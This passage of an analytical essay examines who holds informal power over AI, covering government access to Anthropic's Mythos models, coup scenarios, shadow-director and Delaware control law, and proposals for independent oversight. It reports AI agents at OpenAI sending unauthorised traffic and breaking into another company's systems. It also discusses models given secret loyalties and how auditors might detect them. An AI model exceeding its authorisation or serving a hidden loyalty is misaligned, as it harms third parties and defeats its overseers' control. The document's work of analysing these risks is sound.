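But somebody had to choose whose systems to protect first, and a private company, Anthropic, made that choice. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations. Amazon, Google and Broadcom, which supply Anthropic with money or computing equipment, were also partners. Any sensible list would probably include these three because they run or build so much of the world's computing, but Anthropic was still giving early protection to some of its own business partners.

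Most users had to wait only nine weeks after the announcement for a model of the same class. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, with safeguards against its use for hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers would get Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

The choice then began to move to the government. Kelley and DiMolfetta reported on 10 June that federal technology officials had been waiting for clear directions on how to get and use Mythos themselves (*Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026). Two days later the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to switch off both new models. By 27 June the government had let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again (The News International, *US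 approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026), but Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was still restricted that day (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026). The White House cleared both models a few days later after a security review (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026).

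In mid-July two unnamed sources told CNBC that the administration now decided which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House called participation voluntary. Companies were eager to become "trusted partners", but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about the programme.

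Elected officials have a better claim than a company's executives to decide who gets a dangerous tool, but that claim is weaker if the public cannot find out which official decided, or why one bank got access and another did not. Mythos is a mild case of exclusive access, since well over 50 organisations could use it and compare what they found. Forethought fears a model that only a handful of people can use, for purposes that nobody else sees.

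### Formal office and fear of rivals

Forethought expects that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. All of them hold formal posts, so confidants and investors may be less of a concern. A president can order an army to buy obedient machines and a chief executive can order engineers to retrain a model, but an unofficial adviser like Loomer can do neither. AI might even weaken such advisers, because a leader with an excellent AI adviser has less need for a human one.

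This objection to treating informal power as the main danger is largely right about coups. It applies less to slower kinds of influence, such as a funder's hold over a company that needs his next payment. Some formal posts, such as Musk's at SpaceX, are also unaccountable. And a secret loyalty could serve someone outside the chain of command, such as a former engineer nobody thought to watch. So whether anyone can remove a powerful person matters more than whether that person holds a formal post.

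Another objection is that warnings about coups can help people who want more control for themselves. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project fears that Pentagon officials will misuse the technology, so he secretly makes it loyal to himself. When the president moves towards war, the project head uses it to overthrow the government. At every stage, he could tell himself that he was preventing something worse.

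Milder versions of this reasoning appear in the real cases, such as Postel's reported wish to be able to bypass Network Solutions and the Anthropic founders' argument for their extra votes. People who reason this way may be right that the rival they fear is worse. But if two rivals fear each other, each has a reason to take control first, and the public cannot easily tell which of them is protecting it.

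Forethought replies that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people should want limits that bind everyone. This is persuasive while several companies and officials have a chance of winning. It would be much less persuasive to whoever was ahead once they were confident of winning.

### How typical the cases are

All the cases are here because something visible happened, so they are a poor sample of attempts at informal influence. Suppose that 100 people quietly try to steer an AI company or a ministry. Eighty fail, 20 succeed, and journalists later expose five of the successes. Informal influence works one time in five here and three quarters of the successes stay hidden, but someone who studied only the five exposed cases would think that it always works and always comes to light.

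Studies that start from a wider group of people or documents help to correct for this, but the available ones mainly concern companies that influence governments. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines regulatory capture, in which industry gets government to put private interests ahead of the public's. It draws on 17 expert interviews, one of them with a group, held in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

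| How companies influence AI policy | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting, such as presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics, often through funding | 10 |
| Managing what information officials get | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

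One expert described an executive who had more say in policy debates because he or she was outgoing and knew so many people, which resembles the White House cases. Yet most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues caution that they did not choose the experts at random and looked only at the United States and at harmful corporate influence. They also left out bribes and private threats because these were less relevant there, so the study was unlikely to find a case like that of Montesinos. The interviews took place before all the White House cases from 2025 and 2026.

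A team led by Trinity College Dublin, with members at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere, carried out a larger study. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around existing laws, and the most frequent justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

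The researchers took 25 of the articles from their own collection, which they had built around regulation and capture. They chose the other 75 from Reuters coverage around global AI summits and negotiations over the European Union's AI law. The difference between the two groups shows how much the selection of articles matters.

| | Researchers' own articles | Reuters articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
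| Number of articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that involved lobbying | 40 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Articles about officials moving to industry, or the reverse | 24 per cent | 5 per cent |

Lobbying appeared thirteen times as often in the articles the researchers picked because they were interested in capture. Much lobbying also happens in private, so Reuters may miss a lot of it, and the true share could be well above 3 per cent.

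Two people read each article separately. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and for 35 they had none in common. They then settled their differences together and dropped labels they could not agree on. Because they agreed so little at first, the total of 249 depends heavily on judgement. Birhane and colleagues also say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. An article about a company exaggerating what its product can do counts as an instance even if no official believed the company.

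Companies do not seem to overwhelm regulators with evidence in their public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 comments to American agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses cited less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The result counts against the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. It does not show how much influence companies have in private meetings, which leave no such record.

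This evidence suggests that most influence on AI policy comes, as it did with Sacks and Wiles, through conversations about which problems matter and whom officials should meet. Cases like Montesinos's bribes or the Starlink shutdown are probably much rarer. But neither the interviews nor the news study was designed to examine power inside AI companies or what security agencies ask of them in private, so they cannot show how often an engineer quietly edits a prompt or a company stops its research because an official asked.

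## Which rules reach power that has no title

A law like the ten-year limit on FBI directors would not have applied to Montesinos, because he was formally only an adviser. Such limits bind only the person who holds a particular post. Under other rules, a court asks who makes the decisions in practice, and that person owes duties whether or not they have a job title. American law on government depends mostly on titles. Company law depends more on influence, although in Delaware, where most large American companies register, it does so less than it used to.

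### Advisers and officers in government

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice. Such a group needs a written charter and a fair balance of viewpoints, and must normally announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its papers. The president's science council, which Sacks now co-chairs, works under this law.

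The act covers groups, so it did not apply to Sacks when he advised Trump on his own, or to Loomer when she took her complaints to the Oval Office. It also exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The Super Intelligence Force, whose known members are all officials, can therefore consult AI companies in private.

In 2005 a federal appeals court in Washington held that an outsider counts as a member of such a group only if he has a vote or a veto. The case concerned Vice-President Dick Cheney's energy task force, in which campaigners said lobbyists had taken a full part. An executive can therefore attend every meeting, write the group's first draft and persuade its members to adopt it without bringing the group under the act, as long as he has no vote or veto.

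The criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to people the government employs, paid or unpaid, and a wilful breach carries up to five years in prison. It treats the financial interests of an official's spouse, minor children and outside employer as his own, but not those of his adult children. It covered both Sacks and Musk while they worked for the White House, which is why Sacks needed his two waivers. Special government employees on advisory committees can get a waiver more easily, because the need for their services only has to outweigh the potential conflict. Sacks's move to the science council may therefore have made it easier to get a waiver for his investments, while opening more of his advice to the public. The law did not cover Loomer, who had no appointment, or Tahnoon, and it exempts presidents.

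An adviser can avoid both laws by never taking a job. But he would then give up an office, a staff and probably a security clearance, which many advisers want, so the laws still apply to some influential people.

The constitutional rule on appointing officers comes closer to a test of actual power. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court described an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority. In the 2025 litigation over DOGE, the government relied on the first requirement, arguing that Musk could not be an officer because he held no office. The states relied on the second, citing what he did. If the government were right, a president could avoid a Senate vote on anyone by never creating an office for them, and people in the most irregular positions would face the fewest checks. Judge Chutkan rejected the government's argument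 at an early stage of the case.

Even on the states' reading, the rule covers few advisers. Wiles got departments to agree and Loomer persuaded the president, but someone with the proper authority made each decision. When a court does find a violation, it will usually cancel the decision, which has little effect on the adviser. Peru punished Montesinos more directly, by convicting him of usurping authority. His lack of a title helped prosecutors prove the charge, but they could bring it only after he had lost power.

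### Shadow directors

Since 1917, British law has dealt with people who control a board from outside. Section 251 of the *Companies Act 2006* defines a shadow director as a person whose "directions or instructions" a company's directors are "accustomed to act" on. A person can meet this definition without having shares, a contract or a post.

Since 2015, shadow directors have owed the company the same general duties as ordinary directors, as far as those duties are "capable" of applying to them. One is the duty to avoid conflicts of interest, and a court can make anyone who breaches it hand over the profits. Before then, the courts disagreed, as *Duties owed by shadow directors* (Witney, 2016) explains. In 2005 a judge held that being a shadow director did not by itself create a duty of loyalty. In 2013 another held that shadow directors owed duties at least in relation to the instructions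 they gave.

Witney points out that few well-advised outsiders will meet the definition of a shadow director, which requires them to control most of the board repeatedly. Courts have refused to treat lenders as shadow directors for setting conditions on their money, in one case because the directors were free to reject the offer. But a shadow director need not control every part of the business, and neither side has to think of their communications as instructions.

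Montesinos would fit this definition best, if Peru had had such a law. Channel 2's contract let him vet its political news. If the directors went along with this, he was instructing them on the part of the business he cared about. Microsoft probably would not have met the definition. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without consulting it, so they were not accustomed to obeying it, and it made its requests mostly to Altman and other executives. Musk's warning that he might take back Colossus looks like a lender's condition, which Anthropic was free to refuse.

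The act also has exceptions. People do not become shadow directors merely by giving professional advice, giving instructions under powers conferred by law, or offering guidance as a government minister. If a British minister asked an AI company to pause its research, as the NSA reportedly asked three American ones, the minister would not become a shadow director. A friend of the minister who made the same request would not be exempt, but a single request would not show that the directors were accustomed to obeying him. For most purposes, a parent company is also exempt when it instructs its subsidiary. That exception would protect Alphabet, which owns the British company DeepMind, but not an individual who bypassed Alphabet's board and gave orders directly to DeepMind's directors.

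Since a separate change in 2015, a court that bans a director for misconduct can also ban the person who told him to do it, even if that person influenced no other director. The ban covers taking part in a company's management as well as sitting on its board, so it also restricts people who never wanted a board seat.

### Who controls a Delaware company?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. A Delaware company's "controlling stockholder" has duties to the other shareholders, above all not to get rich at their expense. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, argues in *What History Tells Us About Non-Majority Control* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that American judges have usually decided who controls a company by looking at evidence of influence. In 1938, for example, a Delaware judge found that Charles Guth controlled the company Loft with about 11 per cent of its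 shares, because he was also its president and chairman. The scholars Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means thought in 1932 that someone could conceivably control a company without owning any of it.

From 2006 some Delaware judges applied a stricter test, asking whether a shareholder controlled the board itself and treating 35 per cent of the votes as a rough minimum. Other judges kept to the older approach. In 2024 one of them found that Musk, with about 22 per cent of Tesla, had controlled the company when it agreed his pay package, and she cancelled the package. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the cancellation in December 2025 but, on Laster's reading, let the finding of liability stand.

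By then Musk had moved Tesla to Texas and urged other companies to leave Delaware, and the state's legislature had changed the law. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, as amended in March 2025, a shareholder is a controller only if it

- holds a majority of the votes for directors,
- has the right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board, or
- holds at least a third of the votes and has authority over management, which together give it as much power as a majority holder.

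Even a controller's deals with the company are now mostly safe from lawsuits if either a committee of disinterested directors or the other shareholders approve them. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals for the same protection, unless it is fair.

A plain reading of the definition has odd results for the AI companies.

| Shareholder | Position | Controller? |
| --- | --- | --- |
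| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors and cannot profit | Yes |
| Anthropic's founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes, but elect a minority of directors | Unclear |
| Amazon and Google at Anthropic | 14.7 and 13.7 per cent of the company, generally without votes | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Chooses OpenAI's directors | Yes |
| Microsoft at OpenAI | About 27 per cent | No |

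The definition covers the two bodies that are supposed to protect the public but not the three companies that supply money and computing power. By contrast, British competition officials could find that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI because their test takes into account what a supplier can do.

The case for the new definition is that investors need to know in advance whether the law will treat them as controllers. *Influence Without Control* (Bishop, Grace and Nili, 2026) gives the example of Pershing Square, a hedge fund that bought 14.2 per cent of the Canadian Pacific railway and campaigned until the chief executive and five directors stepped aside. Under Delaware's older approach, a court could have asked afterwards whether the fund had become a controller. The ten leading corporate lawyers interviewed for the paper described this as a growing worry for investors who rely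 on persuasion. *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* (Pollman and Will, 2025) also notes that judges had been finding control at ever smaller stakes. Bainbridge warns in *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions* that the trend could end with courts treating people who own no stock as controllers. That would be strange in a law about shareholders, but a rule would have to do it to reach people who have influence and no title.

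Delaware also had a financial reason to please whoever decides where a company registers, because registrations bring in about $2.2 billion, more than a third of the state's budget (Delaware News, 2025). The *Public Investor Letter in Opposition to Delaware Senate Bill 21* alleged that lawyers for billionaires who had lost in Delaware's courts had drafted the bill. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter on Delaware Senate Bill 21* also urged the state not to pass the bill as it stood.

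Laster's history counters the claim that judges had invented a new kind of control to cover Musk, but it does not show that the older approach works better, a question of policy he treats separately. A clear threshold helps honest investors, but it also lets anyone who wants control without the duties avoid them by staying just below a third of the votes. Bishop and colleagues expect the law to do some good, but they accept that investors can arrange their positions to avoid its definition of control, and that it leaves control through contracts and economic pressure unresolved.

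The gap is especially wide for contracts because another law, passed in 2024, lets a company give shareholders powers that normally belong to its board. *Contract Rights and Control* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2025) describes the dispute that led to it. The investment bank Moelis had promised to get its founder's consent before taking any of eighteen kinds of action, such as mergers and lawsuits, and a court had struck the agreement down. An AI company could now give a funder with 10 per cent of the votes a veto over every model release. The funder would not be a controller under the 2025 definition, because it could not choose most of the directors. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon support a predictable definition but would also count a shareholder as a controller when its contract displaces the board on the decision in question. That would close much of the gap without treating investors who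 merely argue with management as controllers.

Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the 2025 law in February 2026, including its application to earlier deals (Perla, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The decision was unanimous (Delaware News, *Governor Matt Meyer Issues Statement*, 2026). Lawyers still disagree about whether the old test survives for disputes outside section 144. A memo published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025) called the suggestion that it does "jaw-dropping". Both sides can cite the statute, which says that nobody outside its definition can be a controlling stockholder but defines the term only "for purposes of this section".

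A company can also avoid these rules by moving to another state. Musk's 82.4 per cent of the votes would make him SpaceX's controller under any of these tests, but SpaceX moved to Texas. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, objects that Texas now lets companies bar lawsuits by shareholders who do not own a very large block of stock, and argues that such changes could leave a few individuals in control of AI.

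The duties Delaware law places on controlling shareholders would not cover much of what worries people about AI, because they protect other shareholders from a controller who benefits at their expense. For example, if Musk cut off Starlink near Kherson because he feared a nuclear war, he gained nothing that other shareholders did not.

### Named owners, outside supervisors and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to name a person for every major decision. Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The same rule would cover AI agents, which can keep following an instruction after the person who gave it has left. Each agent would have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

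The proposal's named owner has formal authority by definition, so the proposal reaches people without a title only indirectly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a Swedish rule from 1809 under which the king's decisions were void unless a minister also signed them and answered for them. Nobody could dismiss the king, but his ministers had a good reason to refuse him. An executive at xAI who had to sign for each change to Grok's instructions might likewise hesitate to make one to please the owner. The record would also have identified someone responsible for the Grok incidents, for which xAI publicly named nobody.

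A rule requiring a signed record of major decisions would work less well against a trusted adviser. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded minister would sign for a decision that her adviser had in effect made. The record should show that the evidence came from him, but it could miss what he told her by telephone before anyone started writing. A company could also keep embarrassing choices out of the record by deciding that they were not major.

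The outside supervisor would have more power. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team of supervisors inside each company, paid from a common fund so that no company pays its own. The team could stop training runs above a set size, releases of models above a set level of ability, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. Someone who owned most of a company's votes could not overrule the team, and an executive under pressure from a funder could truthfully say that the decision was not his to make. But the team's powers would not cover changes to a system prompt, so it could not have stopped the ones at xAI.

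The arrangement would begin as a contract, and a company could withdraw just when a stop would cost it most. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement would eventually need a law. Legal powers are no guarantee either. Before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss regulator had been concerned about the bank for years and had used many of its powers, but never the strongest.

Companies would also publish how long they took to build each model, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule stating which checks must be complete before the next step. If checking fell from 90 days to 20 while training took as long as before, outsiders would know that someone was in a hurry, but not who. A company could start counting the build time late or define the checks narrowly, so Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to measure both periods. They also say that a review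 can be long and still be done badly.

They support their proposals with fifty older examples, from football referees to bank supervisors, and admit that these do not prove the same methods will work for AI. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Forethought's safeguards

Forethought would build some of the limits into the AI systems. Developers would train models to follow the law, and models that do AI research would refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. The refusal would apply equally to a chief executive, an investor's friend and an engineer. Security measures should hold against senior executives as well as outsiders.

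Auditors would look for secret loyalties in a model's behaviour, its training data and the code used to train it. Lamerton and Roger's experiment shows why the data is worth checking. Developers would also share their best systems with several independent groups, so that no small group had sole access. For governments, Forethought proposes that official AI not serve a party, that armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

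These rules would have been most useful at xAI, where someone told a model to favour its owner. They would do nothing about Loomer, who needed no AI to influence Trump. They could also make developers a new kind of gatekeeper. Forethought wants developers to write limits into their government contracts and, in some cases, to enforce them by technical means. Anthropic had two such limits in its Pentagon contract but no technical way to enforce them. If it had been able to switch Claude off during a military operation, Hegseth's complaint that a supplier wanted a veto would have been much stronger. The danger is smaller if a legislature writes the limits and several suppliers apply them.

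Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that nobody could single-handedly remove government oversight or technically enforced terms, and that leaders who never see an opportunity to seize power may never try. This is plausible for a chief executive whose customers and regulators are watching, but less reassuring for a president whose own appointees do the overseeing.

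### What these rules would cost

Advisers may speak less frankly if other people will read what they said. An expert who thinks a minister's plan is foolish will soften the criticism in a public meeting, or wait and telephone her afterwards. A disclosure rule then pushes influence into the private conversations it was meant to expose. To keep advice frank, Rosenbacke and colleagues would leave objectors' names out of the public summary. They also warn that people who fear personal blame choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

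Witney expects that some large shareholders will stop helping companies in trouble if they cannot tell what duties they might take on. Suppose that an investor would gain £10 million by advising a struggling company's board, with a 2 per cent chance that a court would later find it to be a shadow director. If it were liable only for its own instructions, at a cost of £100 million, the risk would cost £2 million on average and the investor would help. If it might also have to hand over £800 million in profits from its other businesses, the risk would cost £18 million and the investor would withdraw. In this example the investor withdraws because the scope of its duties is uncertain, and it would help if the duty were narrower.

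Rules can also slow the response to an emergency. The NSA's request on cryptography needed no hearing, whereas a formal order might have taken weeks. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest a short emergency stop that only an outside body could extend, with a fast appeal. A response can also be delayed because nobody understands the warning signs. In May 2026 OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised internet traffic from AI agents in its internal tests, but nobody understood what it meant until an audit in July, after the agents had broken into parts of another company's systems.

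The people who oversee AI companies also need oversight. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent body of five to seven people to judge the companies' answers and run the common fund. Its members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one, so they would answer mainly to their own colleagues, as OpenAI's old board and Anthropic's trustees did. The body would publish its funding and its mistakes, and no contributor could supply more than a fifth of its money. It would dissolve after two years if no company or fund took part. If companies did, its members could help decide whether a frontier model reached the public, though no voter, legislature or court would have chosen them.
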